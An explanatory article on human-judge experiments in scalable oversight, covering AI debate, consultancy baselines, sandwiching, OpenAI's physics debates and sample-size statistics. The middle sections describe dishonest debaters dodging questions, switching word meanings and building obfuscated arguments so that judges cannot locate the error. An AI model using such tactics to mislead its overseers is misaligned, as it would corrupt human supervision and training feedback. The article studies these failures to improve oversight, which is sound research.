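# Human-judge experiments in scalable oversight: judge expertise, reliability and sample size

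## What a human-judge experiment tests

Scalable oversight is a family of methods for supervising AI systems on tasks where the supervisor cannot reliably check the answer unaided. Developers now steer models largely through human ratings. People say which outputs they prefer, and training makes the model more likely to produce similar ones. This works as long as the rater can tell a good output from one that merely looks good. Bowman, Hyun and colleagues (2022), in *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models*, described the aim as supervision that stays effective when models have important knowledge or abilities that people lack, or when models deliberately mislead people.

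In human-judge experiments, researchers recreate that situation on a small scale. A judge receives a question they cannot answer alone, along with arguments or advice that may be false, and must decide which answer is correct. Each judge's verdict on a question is called a judgement. The researchers already know the right answers, so they can use accuracy, the share of judgements that are correct, to assess whether the help led judges to the truth or merely persuaded them.

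### Debate and consultancy

Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018), in *AI safety via debate*, proposed debate as a game for two AI systems and a human judge. Both systems answer a question, then take turns making short statements. The judge picks as the winner the one that gave the most true and useful information. Suppose the question is where to go on holiday, and one debater answers Alaska and the other Bali. The first objects that the judge's passport will not arrive in time for Bali. The second replies that an expedited passport takes only two weeks. The judge only has to follow the last point made, and need not have thought of passports beforehand. The proposal rests on the claim that in such a game it is harder to lie than to refute a lie.

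Irving and colleagues supported the idea with an analogy from complexity theory, which sorts problems by the computing resources they need. The analogy replaces the human judge with a fast algorithm *H* that makes no mistakes. If *H* only checks a proposed answer *x* to a question *q*, the system can settle questions of the form ∃x H(q, x), the class NP. If an opponent may reply with *y*, the form becomes ∃x ∀y H(q, x, y), which means the answer stands only if no reply defeats it. Each further turn adds another quantifier, and with enough turns debate can settle any question in PSPACE, a class that computer scientists believe to be far larger than NP. The proof assumes that both the debaters and the judge perform perfectly. Human judges make mistakes, and Irving and colleagues left it to experiments to determine whether people judge well enough for debate to work.

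The usual comparison is consultancy, in which one adviser argues for a single answer while the judge asks questions. Under the standard rule, restated in *Confirmation bias* (2025), the adviser argues for the correct answer in half of the cases. A judge who always believes the adviser therefore scores 50 per cent, the same as guessing. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) treats consultancy as a stand-in for ordinary training on human feedback, where a person rates a model's answer and nobody contradicts it. A session is one complete debate or consultancy that ends in a judgement.

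### Making a gap between the judge and the answer

Debate is meant for questions that have no other source of truth, and on such questions nobody could score the judges. Irving and Askell (2019), in *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists*, suggested starting with subjects where the experimenter knows the answer and the judge does not. If the judge already knew the answer, honest debaters would win no matter how poor the protocol was.

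Cotra (2021), in *The case for aligning narrowly superhuman models*, proposed a more general design called sandwiching, which uses a model that is more capable at some task than one group of people and less capable than another. For example, non-clinicians try to get a language model to give only sound medical advice, using any prompting or training they like, but without asking a clinician or consulting the medical literature. Clinicians then assess the result, and their assessment serves as the ground truth. Cotra wanted the experts completely absent until that point, because any data from them would give the non-experts help they are supposed to do without. Bowman and colleagues replaced the experts with multiple-choice questions that already had an answer key, which made scoring easier but limited the experiment to questions with a settled answer. *Steering LLMs via Scalable Interactive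 Oversight* (2026) applies sandwiching to users who ask a model for software that they cannot check.

A reader's comment under Cotra's post pointed out that an easy way to get non-experts is to withhold time or facts from people who could otherwise do the task. Several debate experiments have used the reading-comprehension dataset QuALITY for this purpose. *QuALITY* (Pang, Parrish and colleagues, 2021) has 6,737 questions with four options each, on stories and articles that average about 5,000 tokens (the word fragments that language models process). Bowman and colleagues put the reading time for one of the stories at 15 to 30 minutes. Five annotators tried each question with 40 seconds to search the text and five more seconds to answer. Another three or five annotators read the whole text without a time limit, and their majority vote, together with the question writer's own answer, determined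 the correct option. The hard subset is the half of the final questions that most of the time-limited annotators got wrong.

Pang and colleagues then gave a sample of the questions to new readers who had the full text, with three readers per question. The majority answer matched the answer key on 93.5 per cent of the questions and on 89.1 per cent of the hard ones. Measured accuracy therefore has a ceiling somewhat below 100 per cent even for people with the full text, which matters when setting a fixed target such as 90 per cent. The ceiling for a debate is unclear, because a single judge would probably do worse than a majority of three, but choosing between two answers is easier than choosing among four.

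In a QuALITY debate, the debaters have the full story and the judge sees only the short excerpts they select. Bowman, in *Adversarial Scalable Oversight for Truthfulness*, described this setup as the main testbed for his group's work in 2023. Hiding the source text creates an information asymmetry between the debaters and the judge. This is cheap, works with almost any judge, and leaves the judge with quotations to check. But a judge who has not seen a story differs from one who could not understand it, since most of these judges could answer the question themselves with the text and half an hour. A supervisor whose difficulty is that the system reasons better has no such remedy.

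Bowman therefore wanted tests in which careful judges with ample resources would still have to rely on the debaters. He proposed GPQA, a set of questions written by people with doctoral-level training in biology, chemistry or physics. People from other scientific fields find the questions difficult even with tens of minutes and a search engine. Carro and colleagues also relied on a gap in knowledge instead of hiding text from judges. They wrote claims about ten scientific and technological developments that few members of the public know well, such as mirror life, and recruited people with no expertise in them. A gap in knowledge is closer to the real problem than hidden text, but it is harder to guarantee because it depends on who takes part. When Bowman and colleagues gave specialised exam questions to five people, one scored 84 per cent unaided, higher than the model and well above the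 57 per cent scored by the other four. The team excluded that participant from the results because the design requires judges who would score lower than the model unaided.

### People in the place of machines

In 2019 no AI system could conduct a debate in ordinary language, so Irving and Askell, both then at OpenAI, proposed that people play the debaters as well as the judge. This makes the debate a social-science experiment that needs no machine learning. They wanted to know whether the winning strategy for a given task and judge is honest.

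If the debaters were picked at random, honesty might win only because nobody had practised lying, whereas an AI system trained to win debates would have had plenty of practice. So the experimenter has to train the debaters, let them play against each other and keep the ones who win most. Even then, there may be a better dishonest strategy that none of them found. Irving and Askell worried most about this kind of error, where a scheme passes the experiment but in fact fails.

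AI debaters are now available, but they have the same weakness in another form. Carro and colleagues used Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 for both sides. Because the model had been trained to be truthful, they feared that two copies might end up arguing the same position in different words, so they instructed each to keep its position consistent. They did not train the model to win, so their judges faced a capable debater that had not learned over thousands of games what fools a human judge.

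Irving and Askell listed nine requirements for a good task, the last two of them desirable rather than necessary:

- The experimenter knows the true answer.
- The false answer is plausible, and the judge does not know the truth in advance.
- The debaters know more than the judge.
- A full proof of the answer would not fit within the debate's length limit.
- The judge can check some facts. Nobody can usefully debate a coin toss that only the debaters saw.
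- No "tells", such as tone of voice or hesitation, give the liar away.
- There are enough questions, judges and debaters for statistical significance.
- The task tests a known human bias.
- The task resembles real uses, such as science or ethics.

Some of these criteria conflict. When a question has an agreed answer, the false answer tends to look weak. Realistic subjects need expert debaters, who are scarce and whose training has mostly taught them to tell the truth. Each restriction also reduces the amount of data available. In a toy version that Irving and Askell describe, two debaters argue over whether a hidden photograph shows a cat or a dog, and each may reveal a single pixel. This version has a known answer and an endless supply of questions. However, the judge can ruin it by giving each debater 15 seconds to name as many details as possible, because inventing details is harder than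 describing a picture one can see. QuALITY does well on most of the criteria but poorly on realism.

Irving and Askell also tried a few informal debates between experts in theoretical computer science, with laypeople as judges. An early one was about whether two classes of problem, PP and BPP, are probably equal, and the debaters wrote the transcript with very little input from the layperson in the room. That person picked the liar because of a misunderstanding about the question, which was easy to correct but which the honest debater never noticed. In a second debate, on how fast quantum computers can solve a standard logic problem, the judge could ask questions throughout. The liar claimed that a fast algorithm exists. The honest debater was allowed to quote one sentence from Wikipedia and chose the rule of quantum physics that the probabilities of all outcomes add up to one, then used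 simple arithmetic to show that the liar's algorithm broke it. The judge in the room and the others who later read the transcript all identified the honest side. They warned against treating these debates as data, but the debates illustrate how a long technical argument can be reduced to one point that a layperson can follow, and how easily that fails when the debaters don't know what the judge is thinking.

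### Strong judges and weak ones

Debate can also make a judge's errors worse. If a judge welcomes any argument for what he or she already believes, the debaters have a reason to supply such arguments, and more skilled debaters will find more of them. Irving and Askell conjectured that debate would correct a judge's errors above some threshold of ability and enlarge them below it, though they called this only an intuition. The range of ability between these two outcomes might be very wide, or the threshold might vary so much from question to question that even strong judges fall short on many.

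If the conjecture is right, the choice of judges can determine whether an experiment finds a gain or a loss. In a mixed sample, debate might help the able judges and mislead the rest, so that the average shows no effect.

This gave Irving and Askell a reason to look for "superjudges". Their model was the superforecasters of Philip Tetlock's Good Judgment Project, amateurs who predicted world events better than many professionals and stayed accurate over several years. Brief training also improved ordinary forecasters, with effects that lasted a year or two. Whether anything similar holds for judging debates depends on how much people differ in skill, whether a test can identify the good judges, whether practice helps, and whether skill carries over from one subject to the next. Only experiments can answer these questions. Judging skill, the ability to tell sound arguments from misleading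 ones, may have little to do with domain expertise, the judge's knowledge of the subject. Irving and Askell noted that expert political forecasters may do worse than non-experts.

### People, questions and minutes

Superjudges would be few, and training an AI system may need many judgements. Irving and Askell could not rule out needing "thousands to tens of thousands of people" and millions to tens of millions of short interactions, though they did not calculate these figures. Irving and colleagues had earlier suggested training a model to predict human verdicts and decide most debates itself, but people still have to supply the verdicts it learns from. Voudouris, Roberts-Gaal and colleagues, in *AI alignment is a human problem*, count limited attention and throughput as one bottleneck in human supervision and limited expertise as another. Resources used to address one are not available for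 the other. The UK AI Security Institute's research agenda, *Cognitive Science*, lists as an open problem whether giving raters more time helps or hurts overall, given that it reduces the amount of data.

A researcher with a fixed budget has to trade off the number of judges, the number of different questions and the time each judgement takes. If the budget pays for 300 hours of judging, the researcher can collect 12,000 judgements at 90 seconds each, 900 at 20 minutes each, or 300 at one hour each. Twenty minutes is the upper limit that Irving and Askell suggested to readers of their quantum-computing transcript.

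The same number of judgements can come from very different groups. Twelve thousand quick judgements could come from 600 people who each spend half an hour on 20 questions, or from 40 people who each spend seven and a half hours on 300. The 300 long judgements could come from 300 people who each take part once, or from 20 people who each take part 15 times and may improve.

Questions also cost money, and Pang and colleagues paid $9.10 for each one in QuALITY, including checks and discarded questions. A one-hour live debate also occupies two debaters, so 300 live sessions with human debaters add 600 hours of debater time. Showing each finished transcript to 40 judges gets more judgments from the same debater time, but those judges can't ask the debaters questions to clear up misunderstandings.

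The time limit also restricts how much the judge can read. At an ordinary speed of about 240 words a minute, a judge can read 360 words in 90 seconds. Carro and colleagues deliberately kept their debates short, but these still run to as many as 600 words. An experimenter who wants 12,000 judgements from 300 hours must therefore test something shorter than these debates, such as a single argument or one quoted passage.

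## Two standards of success: beating a baseline or reaching a fixed accuracy

An experimenter can count a protocol as a success if judges are more accurate with it than without it (the baseline), or if they reach an accuracy fixed in advance, such as 90 per cent. The choice affects how many judgements an experiment needs and what a good score means. OpenAI's Reflection-Humans team started with the baseline standard in 2019 and moved to a fixed accuracy within months.

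### OpenAI's change of plan

Barnes, Christiano and colleagues, in *Writeup*, described their team's work in the second half of 2019. The team originally planned to collect many cheap judgements. Two people would debate in free text, taking turns to write statements of up to 350 characters. Workers on Mechanical Turk, Amazon's marketplace for small online tasks, would then judge the transcripts, and the team would compare their accuracy with two baselines. The easier baseline was the judges' accuracy before they saw any argument. The harder one was their accuracy after reading a single explanation, which might support the right or the wrong answer.

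The team struggled to get good data from the crowdworkers, even after screening for smart ones, because they tried to finish as fast as possible. It also thought that judges might need to talk to the debaters, so it switched to better judges who could. The debates still did not work reliably, even when very smart and motivated judges spent about an hour on them. Careless crowdworkers therefore could not be the whole explanation. The write-up doesn't give the number of these long sessions or the judges' accuracy, so a reader cannot tell whether the judges scored 55 per cent or 80.

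The team attributed the failures to the debates themselves. In theory, an honest debater can direct attention to the flawed part of the opponent's argument until the flaw is obvious, but the dishonest debater often evaded this. In one debate about melting ice, the honest debater asked whether the water level would still stay the same if the density of the ice varied. The dishonest debater pretended not to understand, then asked a new question to take control of the conversation. Judges had trouble keeping track of which objections each side had answered. Collecting thousands more judgements of debates like this would have measured the failure precisely but would not have shown how to fix it.

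Under the new target, judges had to pick the correct answer more than 90 per cent of the time, with at most ten minutes to read the debate and decide. Experimenters and participants also had to feel that dishonest answers were at a fundamental disadvantage. Barnes and colleagues chose this target because they wanted honesty to have a clear, systematic advantage, and because checking a fixed target was much faster than running statistical comparisons against baselines. They expected their existing rules to miss the target, so they stopped using outside judges for most of the work and tested new rules among themselves. When a debate failed, they identified the problem and changed the rules. If debates began to work reliably, they planned to try harder to break them, with more debates, harder questions, outside attackers or a cash bounty.

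In theory, a much lower figure would be enough, because honesty is the best strategy as long as the judge prefers it to every dishonest strategy more than half of the time, as Barnes and colleagues noted. But if honesty wins only 60 per cent of the time, a better way of lying that the debaters missed could bring it below half. An average can also include questions on which the liar always wins, and training would reward the lie every time on those questions. A 90 per cent average leaves less room for such questions than a 60 per cent average, although it doesn't rule them out. The team used 90 per cent to mean "almost all the time" and offered no calculation for choosing it over 85 or 95.

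The questions came from *Thinking Physics*, a book of short puzzles that need careful reasoning and little mathematics. One is about what happens to the water level when a floating ice cube with a large air bubble in it melts (it stays the same). The team had also tried debates about a text hidden from the judge, but preferred physics partly because the concepts themselves confuse the judge, a problem it expected real supervisors to face.

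### What each baseline measures

The two baselines in the original plan are the simplest of several. Each answers a different question about why a judge did well.

| Comparison | How researchers obtain it | What a higher score shows |
|---|---|---|
| Unaided judge | The judge sees only the question and the possible answers | The protocol told the judge something useful |
| Single explanation | The judge reads one explanation, for either the right or the wrong answer | The rest of the debate helped, beyond one side's case |
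| Consultancy | The judge questions one adviser, who argues for the wrong answer half of the time | An opposing debater helped more than the judge's own questions did |
| Following the model | The judge accepts whatever answer the model gives when asked directly | The judge corrected more of the model's errors than he or she introduced |
| Expert ceiling | Experts, or readers with the full text, answer the same questions | Matching it shows that the protocol made up for what the judge did not know |

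Unlike the other four comparisons, the expert ceiling is a goal to reach, and it is the one sandwiching uses. According to *Empirical Progress on Debate*, if a protocol brings non-experts up to this level, that is some evidence that it could also help experts supervise a system that knows more than they do.

The same result can look good or bad depending on the comparison. In the experiment by Carro and colleagues, 41.3 per cent of judges chose the right answer before the debate and 57.6 per cent afterwards, a statistically significant gain (p = 0.028 after correction for multiple tests). But the starting figure was below the 50 per cent expected from guessing, partly because the experiment was designed so that about half of the judges would begin with a mistaken general belief about the topic. The percentages match 38 and 53 correct answers from 92 judges, which gives a standard 95 per cent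 confidence interval of about 47 to 67 per cent for accuracy after the debate. Judges were therefore more accurate after the debate than before it, but they were not clearly more accurate than guessing and fell far short of 90 per cent.

Consultancy poses a different problem because the accuracy of the baseline can change. *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (2024) used consultancy, which has no opponent, as the baseline for both human and language-model judges. As described in *Confirmation bias*, judges in that experiment agreed more often with stronger consultants and became less accurate as a result. If debate accuracy stayed at 75 per cent while consultancy accuracy fell from 65 to 55, the advantage of debate would double even though judges were no more accurate in debates.

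Something similar happened in *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025), where people judged claims about COVID-19 before and after a debate or consultancy session. Among judges with mainstream beliefs, accuracy rose from 64.2 to 71.1 per cent with debate and fell from 63.4 to 55.9 per cent with consultancy. This left debate 15.2 percentage points ahead, but 7.5 of those points came from consultancy making its judges less accurate. For all judges together, debate raised accuracy from 63.2 to 70.1 per cent. The comparison with consultancy is still useful if the alternative in practice is a single persuasive adviser whom nobody contradicts, but it is weaker evidence of whether debate is good enough to rely on.

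Double consultancy is a tougher baseline, in which the judge gets a separate case for each answer without any rebuttal. If debate beats it, that suggests the exchange between the debaters helped, since both groups of judges heard both sides. *Confirmation bias* reports that double consultancy was the strongest baseline tested in one earlier experiment.

In ordinary consultancy, a judge gains nothing by trusting the adviser. In real use, a model would normally give the answer it thinks best, and trusting it might work well. Open consultancy reproduces this by letting the model pick its own side and argue for it. If the model is right on 75 per cent of questions, as in *Confirmation bias*, a judge who accepts every answer scores 75 per cent with no effort. A judge who scores 70 per cent has therefore done worse than by always agreeing, even if they would have scored only 50 per cent alone.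 A fixed target has the same weakness, because a judge who always agrees with a model that is right 92 per cent of the time passes a 90 per cent threshold without judging anything. Debates with assigned sides avoid this problem because the judge doesn't know which answer the model would have given.

*A Benchmark for Scalable Oversight Mechanisms* (2025) argues that judge accuracy relative to consultancy is the wrong measure for AI alignment. It proposes measuring the "agent score difference", which is how much more a protocol rewards a model for telling the truth than for deceiving. Barnes and colleagues similarly asked for an advantage to honesty, which they tried to assess through a high accuracy score and participants' sense of whether lying could work.

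### Failing is quick to show, success is slow

Suppose judges are right 90 per cent of the time and ten of them each judge a different debate. The chance that *k* of the ten are right is C(10, *k*) × 0.9^*k* × 0.1^(10−*k*), where C(10, *k*) is the number of ways to choose *k* judges out of ten. Adding this up for *k* from 0 to 6 shows that a protocol that meets the target would produce six or fewer correct verdicts only about 1.3 per cent of the time. If each debate takes ten minutes to judge, this test takes 100 minutes of judging.

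Ten verdicts are usually enough to reveal a bad protocol. If the judges are guessing, they will get six or fewer right about 83 per cent of the time. A protocol with a true accuracy of 70 per cent is harder to detect, because it produces such a result only 35 per cent of the time. Doubling the sample to 20 helps, since a protocol at 70 per cent then gets 14 or fewer right 58 per cent of the time, while one at 90 per cent does so about 1.1 per cent of the time. A relative comparison needs far more judgements, usually several hundred under each condition to tell 60 per cent from 70.

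Showing that a protocol passes takes more work than showing that it fails. A protocol with a true accuracy of 90 per cent would typically get nine out of ten verdicts right, but one with a true accuracy of 80 per cent gets at least nine right 38 per cent of the time. To claim with 95 per cent confidence that accuracy is above 90 per cent, a team needs a result that would occur less than 5 per cent of the time if accuracy were only 90 per cent. Twenty-nine correct verdicts in a row are enough, because 0.9^29 is 0.047, but 28 are not, because 0.9^28 is 0.052. If one verdict is wrong, the team needs 46 in total, and if two are wrong it needs 61. These numbers assume that the verdicts are independent, which they are not if judges or questions are repeated.

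Even a good protocol will often fail to get 29 verdicts right in a row. The chance of success is only 23 per cent if its true accuracy is 95 per cent, and 75 per cent if it is 99 per cent. In practice a team would plan for a longer run and allow a few mistakes. A run of 61 verdicts at ten minutes each would still take only about ten hours of judging, plus the debaters' time.

Fast iteration also creates a risk of mistaking a lucky run for success. If a team tests five sets of rules on ten debates each, and every set has a true accuracy of 80 per cent, the chance that at least one set gets nine or more right is about 90 per cent. The team therefore needs to test the winning rules again on new debates before announcing success. This matters less while every version is failing, as was the case at OpenAI.

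### What the failures revealed

The team's first remedy for evasive debaters was a stricter format. Each debater supports an answer with two to four short claims, and the other side raises objections. The debate then restarts from one disputed objection. After a few rounds, the judge decides a small, specific point, and whoever wins it wins the debate.

Narrowing the debate exposed a problem with ambiguous words. In the ice puzzle, the liar says that when the air escapes, "the iceberg" sinks lower and displaces more water, so the water spills over. If "the iceberg" means only the ice, its displacement does increase, but this doesn't make the water spill. If it means the ice and the air together, an increase would make the water spill, but there isn't one. The liar picks whichever meaning suits the part under attack, and a judge who sees only that part can easily miss the switch.

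Barnes and colleagues answered this with cross-examination. An AI developer can save a copy of a debater at the moment it makes a statement. The opponent later asks the copy what the statement meant, and the copy doesn't know which part of the argument is under attack, so it must stick to one meaning or risk contradicting itself. With human debaters, a teammate who has seen only the earlier part of the debate can take the copy's place. In the complexity analogy, perfect debaters reach the class PSPACE without cross-examination. With it, they reach NEXP, which contains PSPACE and allows exponentially long proofs.

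The next problem had no such fix. Barnes was playing both sides of a debate about how far water squirts from two pipes. The liar's case used Bernoulli's principle, which links the speed of a fluid to its pressure. She was sure the conclusion was wrong, because without friction it would allow a perpetual motion machine, but she couldn't find the mistaken step. Barnes and Christiano called such arguments obfuscated arguments in *Debate update*, published in December 2020. They contain a few errors, neither debater knows where the errors are, and there are too many steps to check them all.

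A formal example shows how to build one. The liar wants to defend a false claim F and picks a statement A that has an even chance of being true. The liar then asserts that A is true and that A implies F. One of these assertions must be false, since together they would prove F, but nobody knows which. The liar defends each in the same way, with a new statement whose truth nobody knows. This gives four claims, exactly one of which is false, and each is equally likely to be the false one. Five rounds of splitting give 32 claims, so an honest debater who challenges one at random finds the error about 3 per cent of the time.

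The honest debater can't win just by pointing out that an argument is long, because true arguments can be long too. When Barnes and Christiano wrote out honest arguments for their physics puzzles, they reached about 30 claims before they were halfway through. A dishonest debater can always say that such an argument probably contains an error somewhere. To side with the honest debater on a single claim, the judge often had to be at least 99 per cent sure of it, which Barnes and Christiano thought was probably unreasonable. Even that may not be enough for the whole argument, because if 30 claims each have an independent 99 per cent chance of being true, the chance that all of them are true is only 74 per cent.

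The earlier failures may not have been due to the judges, since a more expert judge, or one with another hour to spend, can't be expected to find an error that two physics-trained debaters can't locate. Barnes and Christiano thought that experts can be justifiably 90 per cent confident in far more answers than they can prove to a layperson step by step in a reasonable time. Some of that confidence comes from experience with similar problems, which debaters have no good way to show. In the complexity analogy, giving the debaters realistic limits reduces the protocol's power from NEXP to MA, the class of problems where a fast randomised algorithm can check a short proof. Debate may therefore be unable to reach 90 per cent accuracy with any judge on questions that depend on a long argument.

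The argument for this is stronger than the evidence. Barnes told Daniel Filan on the podcast AXRP that "experiments" was a slightly strong word for her work on debate, and that the team had not robustly shown by experiment that liars can reliably produce obfuscated arguments. The team had built several such arguments, looked them over and concluded that someone with practice could be good at making them. When a reader of the December write-up asked whether other experts had tried to find the flaws in these arguments, the answer was "not systematically". The team had found a plausible way for debate to fail, but it didn't know how often a liar could use it or how often another expert would see through it.

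### Whether the results carry over to stronger AI

Geoffrey Irving, one of the four main researchers on the OpenAI project, had argued for relative results earlier in 2019 in *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists*, written with Amanda Askell. They worried that an absolute result might hold for simple laboratory tasks but fail with more advanced AI. A finding that one debate format is reliably better than another seemed more likely to last. If it did, developers would at least know which format to use, even without knowing how accurate it would be.

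This argument is good for choosing between two protocols, but it helps less in deciding whether to trust either of them. A format that reaches 70 per cent accuracy and beats a rival at 60 still rewards the wrong answer three times in ten. The ranking may also change. Suppose format A wins a comparison because it stops debaters from dodging questions. If later AI debaters switch from dodging to obfuscated arguments, A's advantage could shrink or disappear.

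Irving and Askell also thought that a negative result might be easier to believe than a positive one, because they expected alignment to become harder as AI systems improve. If a debate format already fails with human liars, there is little reason to expect it to do better against more capable ones. The 90 per cent target suits this reasoning because it can reveal failure easily. Success would leave more doubt, and Barnes and colleagues acknowledged that even if their rules defeated every dishonest strategy people could find, they might still not know whether the rules would hold against superhuman debaters.

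A team could reasonably start with a fixed accuracy target and add baselines later. While its protocol fails six times in ten, the team doesn't need a control group to know that something is wrong. Once accuracy is high, the team needs baselines to find out why, because a 92 per cent score could come from easy questions, judges who already knew some physics, or the debate itself.

### Objections to the OpenAI method

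The requirement that dishonesty should "feel" disadvantaged is the part of the target most open to criticism, because the people reporting the feeling had designed the rules and knew the answers, and another laboratory can't replicate a feeling. But a high score can come from a weak liar or an easy question, and someone who has just tried to defend a false answer may notice this when it isn't apparent from the score. The feeling is weak evidence in favour of a protocol and is most useful as a veto, which lets participants hold back a protocol with a good score if they can see how they would have won. Barnes told Filan that she hoped for principled arguments that particular rules exclude whole classes of dishonest strategy, which she considered better than "humans tried to break it and they couldn't".

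The team also picked its questions by hand, looking for puzzles that smart, attentive judges often got wrong, that debaters could reliably get right, and that had no single decisive argument. It described the ideal question as "the easiest thing that should work but doesn't". Results on these questions can't show how well debate would work on physics in general, and the score is probably lower than it would be on ordinary questions. However, choosing questions this way is useful for finding faults in debate.

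Changing questions along the way is more troubling than choosing hard ones. While constructing dishonest arguments, the team realised that several promising questions were underspecified and left room for a different answer. It hoped it could often fix this by changing the question's set-up. That is reasonable when a question really is unclear, but a persuasive false argument can also make a sound question look ambiguous, and rewriting that question could hide the failures the team was looking for. The team later added a "question-definer", a person who knows about as much physics as the judge and clarifies the wording without seeing the debate or the answer, so that people with a stake in the result don't do the rewording.

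The third objection is that the designers took part in their own experiment, most clearly when Barnes played both sides of the pipe debate. A designer who plays the liar may overlook a strategy that an outsider would try, and one who plays the honest side knows the rules better than most users will. Such a team's report that its protocol works is therefore weak evidence. A reported failure is more credible because the designers had good reason to make the protocol succeed, although an inexperienced honest debater could also have caused the failure.

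In *Looking for adversarial collaborators to test our Debate protocol* (August 2020), Barnes asked for outsiders who were good at physics and deception and believed that some dishonest strategy should win. They would face trained honest debaters, whom OpenAI offered $30 an hour and asked to work ideally at least five hours a week for two months or more. If the outsiders failed to break the protocol, the team planned to bring in more of them or offer prizes. The December write-up doesn't give the outsiders' win rate.

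The judges in this plan were again crowdworkers, selected from Mechanical Turk and given five minutes to judge the final round. Barnes and Christiano later described trouble with workers from Positly, another recruiting service, whose judgements were poor partly because of inattention or weak reasoning. The team therefore gave candidates a short test and accepted those who answered all five critical-reasoning questions correctly and got at least one easy physics question wrong. The first condition selected for judging skill, and the second excluded people with enough domain expertise to solve the puzzles themselves. An accuracy of 90 per cent from these judges would apply only to people who could pass the same test. The plan also shows how much a debate's format affects the kind of judge it needs. Smart people with an hour had been unable to judge the free-text debates, but the team now thought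 a screened crowdworker could decide the last round of a structured debate in five minutes.

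## What counts as the sample: judgements, judges and questions

Research papers usually report sample size as a single number, *n*, but in a human-judge experiment it isn't obvious what *n* should count. Three hundred judgements might come from 300 people or from 20, and they might concern 300 questions or 15. Counting judgements gives *n* = 300 in every case, though some of these experiments contain far more information than others. For example, a test that requires 29 correct verdicts in a row needs 29 independent pieces of evidence, and one judge who gives 29 verdicts on similar questions provides fewer.

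### Where the variation comes from

If judges in an experiment are right 80 per cent of the time, a repeat would give a somewhat different figure. New judges might be better or worse, and new questions might be easier or harder. Even with the same questions, new debates would produce new transcripts. The honest debater might find the decisive quotation in one debate about a story and miss it in another debate on the same question. The same judge reading the same transcript on another day might also decide differently.

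Each source of variation shrinks only when the experimenter adds more of that particular thing. If every judge and every question appears equally often, the variance of the measured accuracy is

V(judges)/*J* + V(questions)/*Q* + V(transcripts)/*T* + V(rest)/*n*

where *J*, *Q* and *T* are the numbers of different judges, questions and transcripts, and *n* is the number of judgements. The last term covers a judge's inconsistency from day to day. It also covers lucky matches, such as a judge who happens to know about boats getting the question about boats.

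At 80 per cent accuracy, a single right-or-wrong judgement has a variance of 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.16. This illustration assumes that differences between judges make up 10 per cent of that variance, questions 15 per cent, transcripts 10 per cent and everything else 65 per cent. With one transcript per question, 300 judgements then give the following 95 per cent margins of error.

| Judges | Questions | Judgements | Margin of error (percentage points) |
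|---|---|---|---|
| 300 | 300 | 300 | ±4.5 |
| 20 | 300 | 300 | ±7.0 |
| 300 | 15 | 300 | ±10.9 |
| 20 | 15 | 300 | ±12.1 |

On these assumptions, having few questions is a bigger problem than having few judges. An experimenter who recruits 300 judges but writes only 15 questions should have spent more of that effort on writing questions.

### Which claim the sample supports

The right margin of error also depends on what the experimenter wants to claim. With 20 judges and 15 questions, the same data give a margin of ±3.6 points for a claim about these 20 judges reading these 15 transcripts, ±6.6 points for a claim about similar people reading the same transcripts, and ±12.1 points for a claim about similar people and similar questions.

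*Experiments with More Than One Random Factor* (Judd, Westfall and Kenny, 2017) describes how psychologists often get this wrong. A factor is random if the people or items in the study are a sample from a larger set that the researcher could have used. Psychologists learn to treat participants as a random factor, but often forget that the words in a memory test, or the faces in a study of prejudice, are samples too. They average over the words and analyse only the differences between people. If they then claim that the result holds for words in general, they will report far too many effects that do not exist.

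Another of their examples is a trial of a new therapy for depression. Therapists differ, as patients do, so the results of a trial with two gifted therapists may be due more to the therapists than to the therapy. A debate experiment with two debaters has the same weakness. If one unusually skilled person argues the honest side in most sessions, high accuracy may be due to that person's skill.

For the same reason, *Replicating Studies in Which Samples of Participants Respond to Samples of Stimuli* argues that a replication should use new stimuli as well as new participants, and often more stimuli than the original study. A second laboratory that gave OpenAI's ice-cube puzzle to a hundred new judges would learn more about that puzzle but little about whether debate works for physics.

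In the experiment by Carro and colleagues, the confidence interval for accuracy after the debate, about 47 to 67 per cent, is calculated as if all 92 judges were independent. But the claims concerned only ten developments. If about nine judges considered each development, and their verdicts on the same development had a correlation of 0.1, the interval would widen to about 44 to 71 per cent.

Statistical analysis can generalise only to people recruited and screened in the same way as the judges, so results from graduates who passed a reasoning test support a claim about such graduates. The population of questions is clear if the experimenter drew them at random from a large set such as QuALITY, but much vaguer if a team picked a dozen puzzles because they tended to make debates fail.

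### Power and clustering

To plan an experiment, a researcher first works out how many judgements it would need if all of them were independent. Suppose accuracy is 74 per cent with consultancy and 84 per cent with debate. The researcher wants 80 per cent power, meaning an 80 per cent chance of detecting this difference if it exists, and tests at the 5 per cent level, meaning a 5 per cent risk of a false alarm if there is no difference. The number needed in each condition is

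*n* = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [0.74 × 0.26 + 0.84 × 0.16] / (0.84 − 0.74)² ≈ 256

The figures 1.96 and 0.84 are the normal distribution's values for the 5 per cent significance level and 80 per cent power. The calculation needs no further adjustment if each of the 256 judges per condition judges one question and no two judges have the same question.

If judges serve more than once, their judgements are clustered, and the researcher has to multiply this number by the design effect,

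1 + (*m* − 1)ρ

where *m* is the number of judgements per judge and ρ is the correlation between two judgements by the same judge. ρ is also the share of the total variance that comes from stable differences between judges. At an average accuracy of 80 per cent, ρ = 0.1 means that judges' true accuracies have a standard deviation of about 13 points, so that roughly two-thirds of judges would score between 67 and 93 per cent in the long run. That seems plausible for a mixed group, but it is only an illustration, and a researcher should estimate ρ from a pilot study.

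With ρ = 0.1 and ten judgements per judge, the design effect is 1.9, so the experiment needs about 486 judgements per condition, from 49 judges. With 40 judgements per judge, the design effect rises to 4.9, and the experiment needs about 1,250 judgements per condition, from 32 judges.

The design effect also shows how much information 300 hours of judging provides. The 12,000 quick judgements are equivalent to about 4,100 independent ones if 600 people make 20 each, but only about 390 if 40 people make 300 each. The 300 one-hour judgements are equivalent to 300 independent ones if 300 people make one each, and to 125 if 20 people make 15 each.

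As each judge makes more judgements, the information they contribute approaches that of 1/ρ independent judgements, which is ten when ρ = 0.1. At that value of ρ, twenty judges can never contribute more information than 200 independent judgements, however many they make. Any experiment that relies on a small group of judges, such as one debate study with 19 participants, has to allow for this limit in its analysis.

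### Agreement and accuracy

Judgements also cluster by question, and the correlation within each cluster appears as agreement between judges. Agreement is a sign of reliability, meaning that another judge would probably give the same verdict. People often take it as a sign of quality too, but the verdict may still be wrong.

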